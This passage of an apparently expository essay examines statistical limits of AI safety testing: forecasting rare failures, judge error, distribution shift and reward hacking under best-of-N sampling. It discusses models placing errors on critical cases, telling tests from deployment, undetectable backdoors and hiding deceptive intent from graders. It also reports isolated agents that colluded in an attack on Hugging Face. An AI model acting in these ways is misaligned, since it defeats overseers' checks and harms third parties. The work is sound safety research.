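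The safest remedy is a fresh test set for every round, with the failure probability divided among the rounds in advance. If the first round gets half of the 5% and each later round gets half of the previous round's share, the tenth round's limit is $9.9/n$. If new cases are too expensive, an independent tester can keep the old ones secret and report only whether each model passed. As long as the developer stops at the first pass, each new model can depend only on the fact that the earlier ones failed, so 20 rounds can produce only 20 possible models, and the limit is $6/n$.

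Researchers have to account for their own choices too. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of rounding their adapters and added four bits to the description length to cover the choice. Four bits hardly matter for an adapter of several thousand bits, but they would use up a sixth of a 24-bit allowance. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

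### Forecasting failures that no test has found

An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also estimate, for each query, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer if asked again. They call this the elicitation probability, and it can be positive even if the model has never given a harmful answer to that query.

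Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest in a thousand has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of 1%, the riskiest in 100,000 has 10%, and the riskiest in a million has 32%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from a thousand queries that all produced safe answers.

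Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These errors are large for a safety margin, but a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

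Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than sampling many answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. No test extended a forecast by more than a factor of a thousand.

The $3/n$ rule holds whatever pattern the failures follow, but these forecasts are reliable only if the line stays straight and the test set contains the most dangerous kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

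They also built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an especially effective attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's scores on common prompts are little help in predicting its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for the missing prompts.

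Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to make the forecast more accurate, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. It also made the worst leaks far less likely, but only because the researchers blocked training signals that would have raised a prompt's risk. In a run without that safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of scored examples during training, so it saves work only if the developer makes many forecasts afterwards.

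A different approach makes rare failures more common, then corrects the estimate for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need by repeatedly sampling the original model.

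The same study shows that a single answer can reveal little about how a model behaves over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording one request raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models consume extreme amounts of resources, and its results also depended heavily on which prompts the researchers assumed.

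The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, objects with the example of an original model that insults users by calling them "buffoon" and an unsafe version that prefers "numbskull". Tracking how "numbskull" becomes rarer as the mixture approaches the original model would miss the "buffoon" insults. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that estimate the risk without finding inputs that cause failures, because a search may miss some kinds of failure.

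### When the judge is wrong

More samples bring the estimate closer to the judge's verdict, not to the truth. Suppose the judge is wrong about at most a fraction η of cases. If the judge approves all $n$ tests, the true failure rate is at most

$$\eta + \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the error rate η is 1%, 300 tests lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 2%, and a million tests lower it only to 1.0003%, which still allows about ten million failures in a billion actions. An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for tasks like judging research proposals, where experts often disagree.

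A developer can estimate η by having a more reliable panel re-examine a random sample of verdicts, but the $3/n$ rule applies to that sample too. To show that the judge errs at most three times in a million, the panel would have to re-examine a million verdicts and disagree with none of them.

A judge's wrong objections are much easier to correct than its wrong approvals. If the judge wrongly objects to 1% of good actions, a million tests produce about 10,000 false alarms, and experts can check those. Bad actions that the judge approved are hidden among the other 990,000 or so.

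The limit is also much better if the judge reliably notices a known share of bad actions. If the judge has at least a 70% chance of noticing each bad action, a million clean tests put an upper limit of about 4.3 in a million (3/0.7) on the true failure rate. The developer can measure this share by planting known bad actions among the tests. If the judge catches 300 out of 300, it misses at most 1% of actions like them, with 95% confidence. But no number of tests will reveal the model's real failures if they are of a kind the judge never notices.

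Comparing a forecast with what happens in deployment doesn't expose this problem if the same judge measures both. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so both rates omit any misbehaviour the graders consistently overlook. They note that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may learn to hide that intent.

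## Does a low average error rate prevent serious harm?

Suppose an AI model reviews a million code changes a year for a company and misjudges at most 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Suppose also that 1,000 of the changes affect the software that controls access to the company's servers. A mistake on one of these critical changes costs a million dollars, and any other mistake costs $100.

With an error rate of 0.1%, mistakes that fall at random hit about one critical change a year, and the expected cost is $1.1 million. If all the mistakes fall on critical changes, the same error rate leads to a cost of a billion dollars.

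When critical cases make up a share $c$ of all cases, an average error rate of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/$c$ on the critical ones. If 0.1% of changes are critical, the developer would need an average error rate of at most 0.001% to guarantee at most 1% on the critical changes. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes 300,000 tests without an error. Testing the critical changes separately takes only 300, but someone has to be able to identify them.

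In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute notes that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as random draws from the data. For safety, the worst case is a capable model that controls where the failures occur.

To cause serious harm while keeping its average error rate low, a model would have to recognise critical cases and behave well everywhere else. Recognising them may not be hard, since a copy of GPT-5.2 could already tell nearly all traditional evaluations from real conversations. Testing may not reveal the problem either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no feasible amount of testing will find.

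Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a theorem limiting the error rate to ε should, in practice, count as significant evidence that the model isn't egregiously misaligned. They also find it plausible that people make fewer errors when the stakes are higher, so the remaining errors would be mostly harmless. Both views are judgements about training and people that the theorem doesn't support.

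Errors can also concentrate where they do harm even if the AI isn't placing them there strategically. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulates a learner that decides whether to pursue a task based on how often people have rewarded it in the same situation. After 20,000 rounds, the learner's average regret was about one-fifteenth that of the best fixed rule of a simpler kind. Yet in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task, the learner pursued it more often than the simpler rule did. Its error rate is highest in the rarest of these situations, because it pursues the task with probability $1/(J+2)$ after $J$ encounters with a situation. That probability is 10% after eight encounters and 0.1% after 998.

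According to Bowkis and colleagues, training on human feedback has a similar effect because it leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 research papers are flawed, and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training then removes exactly the kinds of flaw that reviewers catch, the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but reviewers catch none of the remaining flaws.

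### When deployment differs from training

The bounds so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the training or test cases. Suppose a model is wrong about every request in one rare language and right about all others, and that language makes up 0.1% of the test. If it makes up 10% of requests in deployment, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. The rate would have stayed at 0.1% if the errors had been spread evenly over all languages.

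There is a standard correction for a known shift. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in the test and $q(x)$ its probability in deployment. If no input becomes more than $W_{\max}$ times as common, the error rate in deployment is at most $W_{\max} \cdot \varepsilon$. A less strict version uses $W$, the average of $q(x)/p(x)$ over the inputs in deployment:

$$\text{error in deployment} \le \sqrt{W \cdot \varepsilon}.$$

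With ε = 0.1%, both versions become vacuous when their ratio reaches 1,000. That may sound like an extreme shift, but small changes multiply. Suppose each input has many independent yes-or-no features, and each feature is present in 50% of test inputs and 60% of deployment inputs. Every feature then multiplies $W_{\max}$ by 1.2 and $W$ by 1.04. The upper limits on the error rate are:

| Number of features | Using the largest ratio | Using the average ratio |
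|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 24% | 5.7% |
| 50 | vacuous | 8.4% |
| 100 | vacuous | 22% |
| 177 | vacuous | vacuous |

An agent that makes 200 choices in a row, each slightly different from its choices in testing, could have a larger ratio than any in this table. If deployment includes an input that could never have come up in the test, the largest ratio is infinite.

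The developer could instead reweight the test cases so that those more common in deployment count for more. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this for models of human preferences and derives an error bound. Reweighting estimates the error rate in deployment directly, but it needs more data. A sample of $m$ test cases gives an estimate only about as precise as $m/W$ cases from deployment would, so at $W$ = 1,000, a million human judgements are about as informative as a thousand from deployment. The developer also has to know both distributions, which is rarely possible before deployment.

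### Optimising a learned reward

Training against a reward model causes a shift of its own, because it changes the model's answers to increase the predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that the trained model may produce answers that were rare or absent in the original data, and that optimisation steers it towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a reward model's low error on its training data does not ensure low regret for a policy trained against it.

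For example, suppose a language model gives answers worth between 0 and 0.9 points, averaging 0.5. One answer in a thousand is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 1 point. The reward model scores every other answer perfectly, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

Now a developer uses best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A worthless answer wins whenever the sample contains one:

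| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The reward model is the same in every row. A policy that always gives worthless answers makes them 1,000 times as common as before, which is exactly the ratio at which the correction for a known shift becomes vacuous.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no cleverer method can avoid this in general. For any method that relies on the reward model's scores and samples from the original model, there are cases where the regret is at least

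$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{W \cdot \text{mean squared error}}.$$

Here $W$ compares a policy with high true reward to the original model. With a squared error of 0.001 and $W$ = 1,000, the regret is at least a quarter of a point. The bound has no hidden constant and matches the best guarantee any method can have, up to constant factors.

In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, best-of-$N$ sampling at first improved accuracy and then reduced it as $N$ grew. Huang and colleagues propose a method that penalises moving too far from the original model's answers. In the example above, a penalty strength of 0.1 keeps the chance of a worthless answer below 1%, however many answers the model samples. But the penalty makes good answers less likely when the original model rarely gives them.

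*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to measuring a reward model by its squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer scores highest. If the error is instead measured by how often the reward model misjudges pairs of answers, best-of-$N$ sampling is optimal, but too large an $N$ still leads to reward hacking. In the theoretical model of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the answers with the highest rewards. Developers should therefore use human judgements to distinguish excellent answers from ones that only look excellent, even if this barely improves average accuracy.

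Gradient descent finds rare errors more slowly than best-of-$N$ sampling does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model with a single prompt, that wrong rewards hardly matter for a limited time if they apply only to answers the model rarely gives at the start. For the worthless answers in the example, and with features of length one, the theorem guarantees that the trained policy stays within 1% of the intended one up to a training time of about 0.3, where time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Extending this guarantee to a time of 3 would require the worthless answers to have a starting probability below two in $10^{15}$. Real training may stay safe for much longer, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

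A developer can also correct the reward model during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with new human preferences and proves that regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of features the algorithm already has, so it doesn't cover a reward that depends on other features.

### Errors that occur together

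In the debate safety case, an agent that takes 10,000 actions per run at an error rate of 0.1% takes ten bad ones on average. Suppose sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in four million contains that many. But the average would also be ten if a third of all runs contained 30 bad actions and the rest contained none. The safety case therefore needs a limit on bad actions within each run, which an average over all runs doesn't provide.

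Copies of one model also tend to repeat the same mistakes across runs. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one.

Copies can also cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate during a hacking test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which gave them the same reason to start looking for ways to cheat. Together they reached milestones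 that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that most of the activity came from a single internal model and roughly 5% from a second. The incident shows that agents can do more harm together than the sum of what each could do alone, and that isolation between agents can fail. It doesn't measure how strongly errors are correlated in ordinary use.

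The debate safety case relies on runs being isolated from each other, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could interfere with the data centre's reset. Copies of the agent might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can expect the others to reason as it does.

### Limiting the harm

A bound on average error is enough if no single error costs much. With imperfect training, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the low-stakes regret bound would become

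$$O(s \cdot k \cdot \sqrt{T} + s \cdot \varepsilon \cdot T),$$

with $s$, $k$ and $T$ as before. The second term doesn't shrink per decision, however long the developer keeps retraining. In the code review example, $s$, the largest loss from one decision, is a million dollars, and this term comes to a billion dollars a year. If people review the 1,000 critical changes themselves, $s$ drops to $100 and the term to about $100,000.

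This works only if someone can recognise the critical changes in advance and the small mistakes don't combine into a large one. A hundred changes that each look harmless could together open the same access that a critical change protects. Buhl and colleagues similarly worry that research papers could contain true but subtly misleading statements, which could do damage over many runs without any single one counting as an error.

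For important outputs, a developer can repeat the check, as the debate safety case does with finished papers. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of missing a flawed paper, the chance that ten debates all miss it is one in ten billion. But as with majority votes, repetition doesn't help with mistakes the checker makes every time, and a model that chooses its flaws would choose ones the checker always misses.

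Using several different judges helps less than one would expect from their number, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five small models to a group of six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, because the small and leading models shared few mistakes.

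*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem may grow. Using a different type of judge may not solve it, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were also correlated. Before relying on repeated checks, a developer should measure how often the judges miss the same planted flaws.

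Where a single mistake would do too much harm, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any of them, and generating many candidates to reduce the remaining loss. They don't expect this to solve the problem completely. In the reward model example, picking the best of many candidates raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 63%, so the debate would have to be reliable on the candidates that look best.

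The remaining option is to design for the worst case from the start. Suppose the intended goal and a wrong one lead to different actions in 0.1% of training situations, and a model following the wrong goal loses one point in each. Its average score is within 0.001 points of the best possible, so training that stops 0.01 points short of the best may well produce such a model. If the situations where the two goals differ become common in deployment, the model will lose a point in nearly every one.

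*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for average performance can permit this kind of failure, while training that comes close to minimising the largest regret in any situation rules it out. In the example, the wrong goal has a regret of 1 in some situations, far above the tolerance of 0.01. The guarantee holds only if training can generate the situations where the two goals differ and finds the worst of them. A developer who doesn't know what a critical situation looks like may not be able to meet these conditions.

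Worst-case versions of debate allow for badly placed human errors, but only when the argument is robust enough to survive them. In the five-level argument where every level is a 66-to-33 vote, changing the right 0.015% or so of the 9.5 billion answers at the bottom is enough to reverse the conclusion. If people get a random 0.1% of those answers wrong, the conclusion will almost certainly still be right, but a protocol that has to allow for any placement of the errors could not confirm it.
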